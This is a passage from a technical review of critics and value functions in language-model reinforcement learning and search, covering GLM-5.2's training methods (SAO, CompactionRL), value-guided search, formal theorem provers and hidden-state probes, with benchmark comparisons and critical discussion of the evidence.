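The training results do not show that the policy learned to estimate value either. At λ = 1, a critic only reduces noise, so it does no more to encourage the policy to develop its own value estimate than training on final scores alone. Below λ = 1, the critic's estimates at each step affect what the policy learns, but the policy still learns only which tokens to favor in which situations. It can avoid an unpromising method without computing the method's chance of success, because training made that method less likely.

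A critic can also be useful after the training run that produced it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a critic from an ordinary PPO run, freezes it, and continues training the policy with the critic's prediction as the only reward. The same critic can forecast the outcome of unfinished responses, but it is a separate network, so another program would have to apply its forecasts while the model is answering. In SAPO, which Wei and colleagues cite, the policy and critic share most of one network. The shared hidden states must then carry information about value for the critic to work, but the part that chooses the next token may still not use it.

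## Reports from large-scale training

The Chinese company Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, used a critic to train GLM-5.2, an open model it released in June 2026. It had trained its earlier models with GRPO, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5.2's training tasks ran so long that the team split individual attempts into pieces. It could not easily average these pieces, so it switched to PPO. In July, researchers at Tsinghua University, some of them interns at Z.ai, described two parts of the new method and compared them with GRPO on smaller models.

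### Why long tasks break up groups

An agent that fixes software adds every command and its output to the text it works from. That text can outgrow the context window, which is the most text a model can read at once. To stay within this limit, some agents use compaction: when the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary, then continues from the summary and its last few turns. A single attempt then consists of several segments with different starting texts and lengths.

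GRPO's average is meaningful only if all the attempts in a group start from the same text. With compaction, only the first segments do. Some attempts finish without writing a summary, and the others each start their second segment from their own summary, so no group average estimates the value of any one summary.

A developer can still compare whole attempts and give every segment of an attempt the same advantage, but this is crude. Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed, but in one attempt a summary omits the name of the file to change, lowering the chance of success to 0.1. If the agent finds the file again and succeeds, GRPO gives every token +0.5 before scaling. A critic can predict 0.1 from the new starting text, so at λ = 1 the steps just after the poor summary get +0.9.

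### Training on one attempt at a time

Groups also cause delays in asynchronous training, where some machines generate attempts while others update the policy. Z.ai already trained asynchronously before GLM-5.2, as *GLM-5* (2026) describes. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group cannot be used for training until its slowest attempt finishes. By then the policy has changed, so the faster attempts come from an older version of it. The paper's method, SAO, makes one attempt per problem and trains on it as soon as it finishes. Because SAO has no group to average, it needs a critic to provide the baseline.

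SAO also handles outdated tokens more strictly than PPO. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model generated it, and ignores the token if the ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments). PPO's clipping would still use some of these tokens, such as one with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen sharply.

The researchers updated the critic twice for every policy update and pretrained it on more data. They also froze its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, because these layers had made its training unstable. They set λ to 1 for the critic and used *VAPO*'s length-adaptive λ with α = 1.5 for the policy, so the policy relied on the critic much less than in *VAPO*.

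Tool output needs separate treatment because the model does not write it. SAO computes a TD error from the last token of one action to the first token of the next, skipping the critic's unreliable predictions on the tool output in between. Hou and colleagues say this filters out the randomness of the environment, but the next action starts after the model has read the tool's output, so a lucky search result still raises the TD error.

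The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems with Python. Each update used 128 attempts, which came from 128 problems in SAO and 16 in GRPO.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's token filter | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
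| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its scores come from before the collapse. The token filter, which doesn't involve the critic, accounts for most of the difference between GRPO and SAO. When both methods used the filter, SAO led by about four points on each test. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, it led 29.8% to 27.0%. A clear gap appeared only after about 400 updates.

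This comparison is fairer to GRPO than one with its plain version, but the two methods still differ in more than the critic. SAO trained on eight times as many problems per update and did not have to wait for groups to finish. Wei and colleagues found that critics help most with small batches, and 128 attempts is a fairly small batch for agent tasks. Hou and colleagues averaged the mathematics scores over 4 to 16 evaluations, but they do not report repeated training runs.

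Their other experiments give more direct evidence that single-attempt training needs a good critic. When they replaced the critic with the average of the last eight scores on the same problem, AIME accuracy was 79.8%, slightly below its starting value. Updating the critic only once per policy update lowered AIME accuracy by 2.3 points and BeyondAIME accuracy by 5. Unfreezing the attention layers lowered AIME accuracy by 6.7 points but BeyondAIME accuracy by only 0.3, so the size of any one effect is uncertain.

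They also tried giving every token in a turn the same advantage. After 400 updates, the better of two such versions scored 87.3% on AIME, compared with 89.8% when each token had its own advantage. This result is consistent with the token-level adjustment in Ren and colleagues' MPO.

A critic is also useful when a model gets only one attempt at each prompt, as when it learns from live users. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the rewarded style changed twice during training. The model's rewards recovered quickly after each change with a critic, but more slowly when the baseline was an average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards from before the change.

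### Carrying credit across a summary

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write better summaries as well as to do the task. They first showed that when GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller Z.ai model, did the task, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote the summaries.

CompactionRL gives every segment the final score of the whole attempt. If the training program simply placed that score at the end of each segment, early actions would seem closer to the outcome than they were. The method therefore computes an ordinary advantage within each segment, $A^{\text{loc}}$, and shrinks it according to how much the model wrote afterwards:

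$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

Here $s$ is the segment, $i$ is the token's position in it, and $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. If the poor summary in the earlier example ends halfway through the attempt, and λ depends on the length of the whole attempt with α = 1.5, the factor is about 0.72.

This formula carries the final score across segments, but not the critic's estimates. A full calculation would compare the value before the summary, 0.5, with the value at the start of the next segment, 0.1, and assign the whole drop of 0.4 to the summary. CompactionRL uses the final score instead of the second value. Averaged over many attempts, the poor summary gets about −0.29 instead of −0.4, so training still discourages it, but less strongly. If the agent recovers at the very end of one attempt, the summary gets +0.36, while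 the full calculation would give +0.25. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is an approximation. They chose it because the full calculation would have to work backwards from the last segment, so the program couldn't process segments in parallel.

The CompactionRL paper compares its method with SUPO, a GRPO-based method that also trains the summaries, on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. Terminal-Bench 2.0 measures how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line.

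| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| SUPO | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| CompactionRL without equal token weights | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL without the cross-segment factor | 63.0% | 22.5% |

Li and colleagues credit the critic for the lead over SUPO, but the version in the fourth row also has a critic and does no better than SUPO. That version averages the loss within each segment first, so a short summary counts as much as a long stretch of work, and attempts with more summaries count more. So the critic alone was not enough to produce the gain, and the table has no result for SUPO with only a critic added.

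The comparison weakens the old objection that critics need too much compute. Both methods used the same 1,405 problems and about 11,000 attempts, and CompactionRL took 1,472 GPU-hours while SUPO took 1,600. Repeating CompactionRL's training with two random seeds gave similar results. The SWE-bench scores come from a sample of 200 tasks, so the 4.6-point lead there is about nine tasks.

### KAT-Coder-V2.5 and Occamy-1.0

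Other developers have adopted critics for similar reasons. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) gives three for using one to train a coding agent. The first is again that software around the model splits sessions into pieces with different starting texts, when it compacts them, rewrites queries or hands work to sub-agents. Second, a critic can use information hidden from the policy during training. Third, PPO can penalise a particular bad action, such as a faulty tool call, without penalising the whole attempt.

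The third advantage depends partly on extra rewards. The team penalises faulty tool calls directly and gives failed attempts partial credit for finding the right files or passing some of the tests. These rewards contain information that a final pass-or-fail score lacks, so any benefit from them is separate from the benefit of the critic.

The second reason raises a more serious problem, because the KAT-Coder critic may see later turns and the final result of the attempt it is evaluating. Manvi and colleagues had warned against this because it can leave the policy almost nothing to learn from. The KwaiKAT Team says the extra information reduces noise, but its description of the critic includes no safeguard against removing the useful signal too.

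Accio used both approaches to train Occamy-1.0, an agent for office and business tasks. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes an early stage of reinforcement learning that compared groups of attempts at the same task. This stage rewarded attempts that took fewer steps than others with equal accuracy. The team then averaged the resulting model's weights with a second model's, and trained the combined model with SAO and CompactionRL's treatment of segments.

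That last stage consisted of 100 policy updates, each using 128 tasks with one attempt per task. The critic started as a copy of the policy and was pretrained for 20 steps. As in Hou and colleagues' experiments, the team updated the critic twice for every policy update, set the critic's λ to 1, and set the policy's α to 1.5. The team reports that SAO typically needed a fairly long critic warm-up, and that rewards often stayed nearly flat for a while even afterward.

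During this stage, the score on Claw-Eval, a test of general agent work, rose from 79.2 to 82.2. The WildClawBench score rose from 48.28 to 49.16, while the score on AutomationBench, which tests work across several applications, fell from 29.0 to 27.6. These changes measure the effect of more training on a particular set of tasks. To measure the critic's contribution, the team would also have had to continue training the same combined model with GRPO and compare the results.

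### What the released models can show

GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 62.0 for GLM-5.1, according to Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. How much the critic contributed to this gain is unclear, because Z.ai also extended the context window to one million tokens and changed the model's architecture, and it has not published a version of GLM-5.2 trained with GRPO. The two method papers mention that Z.ai used their techniques for GLM-5.2, but their experiments are all on smaller models.

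GLM-5.3 followed in August with fewer changes. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the same base model and attributed the improvement to post-training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company applied GLM-5.2's recipe, including SAO, to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Since both versions used SAO, the improvement shows that training with a critic can continue to work at a larger scale, but not that it works better than GRPO.

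Even an end to training collapses is weak evidence that a new algorithm works. The KwaiKAT Team initially blamed its algorithm for crashes and slow progress, and spent considerable effort adjusting it. The team then found that about 16% of a sample of early attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the agent worked. Some of these failures reversed the result of a correctness check. After the team reduced the error rate to below 2%, collapses became about ten times rarer. If the team had introduced the critic at the same time, it could easily have credited the critic for the improvement.

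Z.ai's main reasons for the change were also practical. A critic lets training use each attempt immediately and handle attempts of different shapes. Both are good reasons to use a critic, even if its step-by-step estimates add little to the model's reasoning.

### Critic-free training and undisclosed methods

Group comparisons remain common. Li and colleagues write that recent training for reasoning often favours methods without a critic, and they name two systems, SUPO and Memex(RL), that use GRPO even for agents that manage their own context. Groups also make some rewards easier to define. For example, Occamy-1.0's reward for taking fewer steps requires comparing several attempts at the same task.

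OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no comparable account of how they compute advantages for their current reasoning models. It is therefore unknown whether they trained those models with a critic, and the models' strong results are not evidence for or against using one. OpenAI did use PPO with a value function for InstructGPT in 2022, but that model learned from human preferences and did not write long reasoning traces.

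## Search guided by a value function while answering

Anyone who can sample from a finished language model can add a value function to it, even if its developer trained it without a critic. A separate network, called the value model, usually produces the estimates, and an outside program uses them to decide which of the language model's text to keep.

A gain from search means little without a comparison to other uses of the same computation, such as generating more answers and taking the most common one (a majority vote), allowing longer traces, or running a larger model.

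### Choosing answers and pruning traces

The simplest search methods score only complete answers. Best-of-N samples N answers and returns the one with the highest value. Weighted majority voting adds up the values of all attempts that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

In the counting problem, suppose five of eight attempts end at 53 and three at 47, the right answer. A plain majority vote returns 53. If the value model gives each wrong attempt 0.2 and each right one 0.7, the totals are 1.0 for 53 and 2.1 for 47, so the weighted vote returns 47. Best-of-N also returns 47, but one bad estimate can change its result. If the value model gives 0.95 to one of the wrong attempts, best-of-N returns 53, while the weighted vote still returns 47 because the total for 53 rises only to 1.75.

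Beam search can rank unfinished traces by estimated value instead of by probability. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes how the policy writes several possible next steps for each trace and the program keeps only the few traces that score best. A trace that scores poorly at one check is permanently dropped, even if the policy would have recovered.

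### One step of tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the weaker options and can return to them. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, give the full procedure for an open program that searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each step is a tactic, a short command that changes what remains to be proved. Their value model predicts how many more tactics a proof needs, and the program scores each tactic $a$ by

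$$\gamma^{k(a)} + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $k(a)$ is the average estimate of how many tactics will remain after $a$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1, so the first term is larger when fewer tactics are estimated to remain. $P(a)$ is the probability the policy gives to $a$. $N$ is the number of times the search has visited the current state, and $n(a)$ is the number of times it has tried $a$. The second term favours tactics to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried, and $c$ sets its weight.

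Suppose the search has visited a state 16 times and knows three tactics, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$:

| Tactic | $k$ | $P$ | $n$ | Value term | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| C | 8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The program selects B, although the policy gives A a higher probability. In the state that follows B, the policy proposes a new tactic and Lean runs it, which adds a new state to the tree (expansion). The value model then estimates that this new state needs 17 more tactics (evaluation). Finally, the program passes the estimate back up the tree (backup). The new state is one tactic beyond B's, so the estimate counts as 18 for B, and this sixth visit raises B's average from 3 to 5.5. B's score falls to 0.74 and A's is now 0.76, so the program visits A next. B stays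 in the tree, and the program can select it again later.

A simpler method, best-first search, always extends the state with the highest value. *HunyuanProver* (2024) notes that any bias in the critic harms this search, because nothing else guides it. An exploration term would let the search also extend states that the critic underrates.

Unlike chess, proofs and text have no short list of legal moves, so Reap samples a few tactics at each state and adds more as the search revisits it. A tactic can also split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. Reap then uses the hardest unproved goal to estimate how much work remains, and tries that goal first because proving the easier ones is useless if the hardest has no proof.

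### Early value models for text

In *Don't throw away your value model!*, an early paper on value-guided search for language models, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the critic from PPO training to guide Monte Carlo tree search while the model wrote.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) trained a scorer for mathematical reasoning on labels from sampled continuations, so its "process reward model" is closer to a value function.

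*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) argues for scoring each step by the change in value it produces, measured with a second policy. If the main policy almost never solves a problem, its value is near zero after both good and bad steps, so the change in value doesn't show which step was better. A second policy's value might rise from 0.3 to 0.6 after the good step and fall from 0.3 to 0.1 after the bad one. The paper's process advantage verifier adds the second policy's advantage to the main policy's Q-value. However, this may reward steps towards a solution that only the second policy can finish.

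### Value-Guided Search on long traces

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a value model for long reasoning traces. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, they collected 14 traces from four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. A trace from a DeepSeek model typically contains hundreds of line breaks, so instead of running several continuations from every step, they cut each trace at four random points and had the smallest model finish it once from each. They then removed the problems that the smallest model never solved, which left 2.5 million examples.

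A single continuation gives little information about the value at one point, but the value model learns from many similar texts, as a critic does. It has 1.5 billion parameters and predicts, at every token after the cut, whether the attempt will end correct, incorrect or unfinished at the limit of 16,384 tokens. The value is the probability it assigns to "correct". Because the small model wrote every continuation, the value model learns to predict the small model's chance of success, whichever model wrote the beginning.

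During search, the policy writes blocks of 4,096 tokens. At the end of each block, the program keeps the better half of the candidates and has the policy continue each of these in two ways. With larger budgets, it runs several independent searches to keep the attempts varied. A weighted majority vote picks the final answer. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, these were the average scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, another American school competition:

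| Method | Attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 256 | 39.7% |
| Weighted majority vote | 256 | 43.2% |
| Search, then weighted vote | 256 | 45.7% |

The value model added 6 points over majority voting, 3.5 from scoring finished answers and 2.5 from guiding unfinished ones. The 2.5-point gain is small given that runs vary by about one point, but another experiment supports it. When the program chose blocks at random and kept the weighted vote at the end, accuracy was lower across the budgets tested. These results are direct evidence that a value estimate can improve an answer when a separate procedure acts on it. The policy only continued whichever block the program had kept and did not judge its own progress.

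The researchers used AIME 2024, one of the four tests, to select the value model and to tune block size and beam width. That choice does not explain the gain, because search led majority voting by more on the other three tests, scoring 37.0% against 29.2%.

### What the same computation could buy

The comparison holds the number of attempts fixed, but the value model adds more computation than Wang, Zhou and colleagues estimate. They put the increase at only 0.024% of the computation used to write the traces, counting one token for each check. However, the value model is a separate network that has to read every token in a block before it can score the block. By the paper's formula, a 1.5-billion-parameter value model needs as much arithmetic to read a full trace as a policy of the same size needs to write it. Reading is much quicker than writing because a processor can handle all the tokens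 of a block at once, so the time taken rises by less than the amount of arithmetic.

A fair comparison for 256 guided attempts is therefore a majority vote over as many as 512 attempts. Doubling the number of attempts in the vote would probably not close a six-point gap, because the most common answer among 256 is usually still the most common among 512. The paper's claim that search needs far less computation to match majority voting deserves more caution.

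Search compares less favourably with using a larger model. The paper estimates that, for full-length traces, the 256 small-model attempts take about 27 times as much computation as one attempt by the 14-billion-parameter model, which scores 49.8% without search. The 14-billion-parameter model reaches 61.0% with 64 guided attempts, but these take about 24 times as much computation as one attempt by R1, which scores 60.8%. Search makes more sense when a developer cannot run a larger model or is already running the best one available.

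The gain over majority voting also shrank as the policy grew. It was 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 attempts, and 1.4 points with the 14-billion-parameter model and 64 attempts. On AIME 2025, search lowered the larger model's score from 67.0% to 59.6%. The researchers suspect that the larger model's traces were less similar to the value model's training data, which came from continuations by the smallest policy. The value model was also predicting the wrong quantity for the larger model, since a stronger policy can succeed from positions where a weaker one fails.

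Some of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the token limit. Up to half of the small policy's unguided responses hit the limit, and search shortened the average response from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. Favoring traces that will finish is a legitimate use of a value function, but a higher limit might have provided some of the same benefit, and the comparison with majority voting does not test that. Search still helped after the researchers trained the small policy further with PPO, so it can add to the gains from reinforcement learning.

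*KARL* (2026) applies the method to an agent that finds short factual answers in a collection of documents. It trains a value model on the agent's own attempts and runs several searches in parallel, each splitting in two at every branch. Weighted voting beat plain voting, and best-of-N did worse. All three methods chose among attempts produced by the guided search, so the comparison shows the benefit of scoring finished answers but not how much the guidance helped.

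### Formal proofs: AlphaProof and Aristotle

Search is safer in formal mathematics because Lean checks the finished proof. If the value model overrates a hopeless state, the program wastes time on it but cannot return an invalid proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses one 3-billion-parameter network to propose tactics and estimate value. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the expected number of tactics needed to finish the proof. A state with several goals takes the value of its longest branch. The network learned from searches on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry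 problems after days of computation. Together with a geometry system, it earned a silver medallist's score.

Its results improve with more search. Raising the search budget from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's processors solved over 10 percentage points more problems on each of two hard benchmarks. The policy, the value estimates and the tree all contribute to this gain, so it can't be attributed to the value function alone. Training also reduced the need for search. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not do even with far more.

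Harmonic, an American company, built Aristotle, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal result. According to the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025), one model with over 200 billion parameters serves as both policy and value function, and a special token selects the task. Harmonic trains the value function on states that the search proved and on nearby states that it disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. These nearby states are useful because they differ from successful proofs in the choices that mattered. The search also tries to prove the negation of each goal so that it can abandon false goals.

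Aristotle's policy writes a hidden reasoning trace before it proposes a tactic, so the outer program searches over the results of the model's deliberation. Aristotle also breaks problems into smaller lemmas and retrains on its failed attempts. Its Olympiad result reflects all of these parts. ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached the same level that year by writing whole proofs and revising them after Lean reported errors, so a value-guided tree search was not necessary to reach that level.

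*LeanProgress* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the value estimate. It trained a model to predict how many steps a proof still needs, then compared two versions of the same best-first search. One ranked partial proofs only by the probability the policy gave to their tactics, while the other also used the predicted number of remaining steps. With a limit of two minutes per theorem, the second version proved more theorems. The equal time limit makes the comparison fair, because time spent on predictions leaves less for trying tactics.

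Search can also improve the value model. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) found that estimates backed up through its search tree trained a better value model than labels recording only whether a goal was solved. Those labels give 0 to nearly proved goals and hopeless ones alike, while the backed-up estimates distinguish between them.

Comparisons with provers that write whole proofs are harder to interpret because a single try can take very different amounts of computation. Each try by Reaper-1, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Wang, Ren and colleagues trained for Reap, was a search with up to 8,192 simulations, while each try by a whole-proof model was one written proof. Within 32 tries, Reaper-1 solved 79.9% of miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. A whole-proof model of the same size solved 76.6%, and others with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved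 86.1% and 84.6%.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

DeepSeek tried the same cycle on open text, hoping that each search would improve the model and so the next search. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the attempt among its failures. The team prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps and searched over the steps with a value model trained in advance. It then trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, intending to repeat the process.

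The DeepSeek team gave two reasons for the failure. First, text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the team limited how far the search could extend each node, and the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, the value model guides every step, so its quality limits the whole search, and the team found it hard to train one accurate enough to keep improving. The team concluded that tree search can help at answer time with a value model trained beforehand, but that repeated self-improvement remains a major challenge. It reached a similar conclusion about process reward models, which ranked finished answers well but gave little benefit in large-scale training for the computation they took.

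Value-Guided Search avoids the first difficulty by making decisions rarely. It uses blocks of 4,096 tokens, so it checks each trace at most four times and never has to define a step. Smaller blocks lowered accuracy, which is consistent with DeepSeek's experience. The researchers trained their value model only once, so they did not face the second difficulty.

*DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search inside reinforcement learning. It extends each node by 256 tokens, for at most about 64 extensions, and reports that this length gave the best balance of coverage, stability and compute use. Longer extensions left fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution. The search can explore widely during training because a program can check answers against the known solution, whereas at answer time only the value model's estimate is available.

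Search can also improve strong reasoning models less than weak ones. Majority voting raised R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0%, or 27 problems, so even a perfect value model choosing among those attempts would have solved only one more problem than majority voting. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Value-Guided Search, majority voting scored 39.7%, while at least one of 256 attempts was right on 63.9% of problems. Choosing among attempts can therefore help a weak model much more, though a guided search can in principle also reach answers that none of the independent attempts found.

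A long reasoning trace can replace outside search. On problems from 2024 competitions, R1 used 8,793 reasoning tokens on average and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, wrote 711 tokens per answer and solved 24.7%. Giving GPT-4o 16 attempts and a majority vote barely helped, although the attempts together contained more text than R1's average trace. The two models differ in many ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that revising earlier work is better than starting over. To be useful, an outside search has to add something to the trying, checking and backtracking that a reasoning model already does.

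### Searching with an imperfect scorer

A search looks for text that the value model rates highly, and some of that text owes its rating to the value model's mistakes. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, worked out how this grows with the number of candidates. In their model, one of $n$ candidates is correct and has a true quality $\Delta$ above the others. The scorer adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every score. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, while the best of the wrong ones benefits from the luckiest of $n-1$ draws, worth roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. This exceeds the true gap once the number of candidates passes

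$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$\hat{n}$ is between 2 and 3 when the gap equals the noise, about 8 when the gap is twice the noise, and about 91 when it is three times the noise. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore supports a much wider search.

The researchers interpret $\hat{n}$ as the point beyond which search is expected to make answers worse, but their assumptions do not imply this. Suppose there are 16 candidates and the gap equals the noise. Picking the highest score then finds the correct candidate about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for picking at random. With noise of this kind, picking the highest score always beats picking at random. Search can make answers worse only if the scorer's errors are systematic, meaning that it repeatedly gives high scores to some kinds of wrong text.

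Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on 5,975 questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One scorer was Math-Shepherd's. The other was the policy's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it finds its own text, which requires no extra training. With four beams, the program compared 16 candidates at each step:

| Model | One beam | Four beams, Math-Shepherd | Change with four beams, perplexity |
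|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | about 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | −5.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | −3.9 points |

The same search improved results with Math-Shepherd's scorer and worsened them with perplexity, so the quality of the scorer matters a great deal. The declines suggest that perplexity systematically favors fluent but wrong steps, although Llama's four-beam score had a standard error of 3.4 points and part of its fall may be chance. Four beams generate about 16 times as much text as one, and the baseline was a single attempt, so a majority vote over 16 attempts might have gained as much as the search did with Math-Shepherd's scorer.

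Other studies have found systematic errors. Dalal and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2023), who used an imperfect reward model to choose among more and more answers and found that true quality fell after a certain point. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that increasing N does not always improve best-of-N. Systematic errors may also explain why Rafailov and colleagues' summaries grew longer and won less often when they used many beams.

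Weighted voting limits the damage from one overrated answer. In Value-Guided Search, searching no longer brought an advantage when best-of-N replaced weighted voting for the final choice. Consulting the value model less often leaves fewer chances to select for its mistakes. Neither method can correct an error that many traces share. In one HMMT problem, the policy misread which number it should take the square root of, and the value model still gave the trace 0.337, well above its score for some less subtle failures. If many traces shared a plausible misreading, voting would reinforce it.

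### Steering the reasoning of robots

Value models can also guide the choice of individual tokens. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this to two robot policies that write a short piece of reasoning before they act. Its value model, TRUST, uses the camera images and the unfinished reasoning to predict whether the completed reasoning will be correct. A large multimodal model labelled the training data by judging whether each reasoning trace described the scene accurately and proposed suitable behaviour.

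TRUST intervenes only when its estimate falls below a threshold. It then multiplies the probability of each of the ten most probable next tokens by $\exp(\beta(g - \bar{g}))$, where $g$ is the predicted log-odds of success with that token and $\bar{g}$ is the average over the ten. In the driving experiments $\beta$ was 15, so log-odds 0.1 above the average raised a token's probability about 4.5-fold relative to a token with average log-odds.

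Steering added about 81% to the driving policy's computing time, so the researchers compared it with best-of-4, which took about as long and used the same value model to choose among four complete traces. The judge rated 75.9% of the unsteered reasoning correct, 85.9% with best-of-4 and 90.0% with steering. Steering can correct a trace even when all four samples would have been wrong, but it also made more correct traces wrong than best-of-4 did, 5.6% against 1.4%. On a subset of 100 scenes, a second judge found a smaller improvement from steering, from 67.8% to 79.5%, so TRUST had not merely learned to satisfy the first judge.

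The driving improved less clearly. In 300 difficult simulated clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32 with steering and stayed at 46 with best-of-4. But the researchers chose the difficult clips by how far the unsteered car strayed in these same runs, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, because they rose from 98 to 104 in the clips outside the difficult set. The car's average deviation from the correct path fell significantly over the full set, by about 5%.

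The second policy controlled a robot arm. Steering raised the accuracy of its statements about whether the arm was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the accuracy of its choice of action from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the arm's success rate over 1,509 tasks went from 78.9% to 78.3%. To find out why, Karnik and colleagues replaced the reasoning in 100 episodes. The arm succeeded in 86 with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with none, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The value model had improved the reasoning, but the arm's movements did not reliably follow it.

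## Reading value estimates from hidden states

Value-guided search usually relies on a separately trained value model. The language model's own hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer and token, may provide estimates with less computation. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested whether a model can predict its own success, both by asking it directly and by training a predictor on its hidden states. Many researchers have since trained such probes and reported high accuracy, but much of that accuracy may come from recognising hard questions, which is far less than a value function provides.

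### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save a hidden state $h$ from each run, and record whether the answer was right. The most common probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ tends to be high for successes and low for failures. The language model itself stays the same.

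Researchers prefer simple probes because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct answer to a sum even when the model's output was wrong. The probes might have learned to add, but then they should have succeeded at any layer where they could read the two numbers, and they succeeded only in the deeper layers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model had computed the answer.

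The probe also has to be tested on questions it wasn't trained on. Hidden states from the same trace are very similar, so a probe could do well by memorizing traces from its training data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore divides the questions into five groups and tests each group with a probe trained on the other four.

Most studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. In the counting problem, three of eight attempts succeed, so there are 15 pairs of one success and one failure. A probe that ranks 12 of them correctly, with no ties, has an AUC of 0.8. A probe whose score depends only on the question gives all eight attempts the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5,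 the same as random guessing. AUC measures only ranking. If every success scores 0.51 and every failure 0.50, the AUC is a perfect 1, but the scores are poor estimates of the chance of success.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the model uses it. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports dialogues in which a value changes and the model wrongly answers with the old one. A linear probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in a Qwen model and 82.2% in a Llama model. With shuffled labels, the average was only 3.2% to 6.4%, so the probe had found real information that the answers did not reflect.

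### Before the model answers

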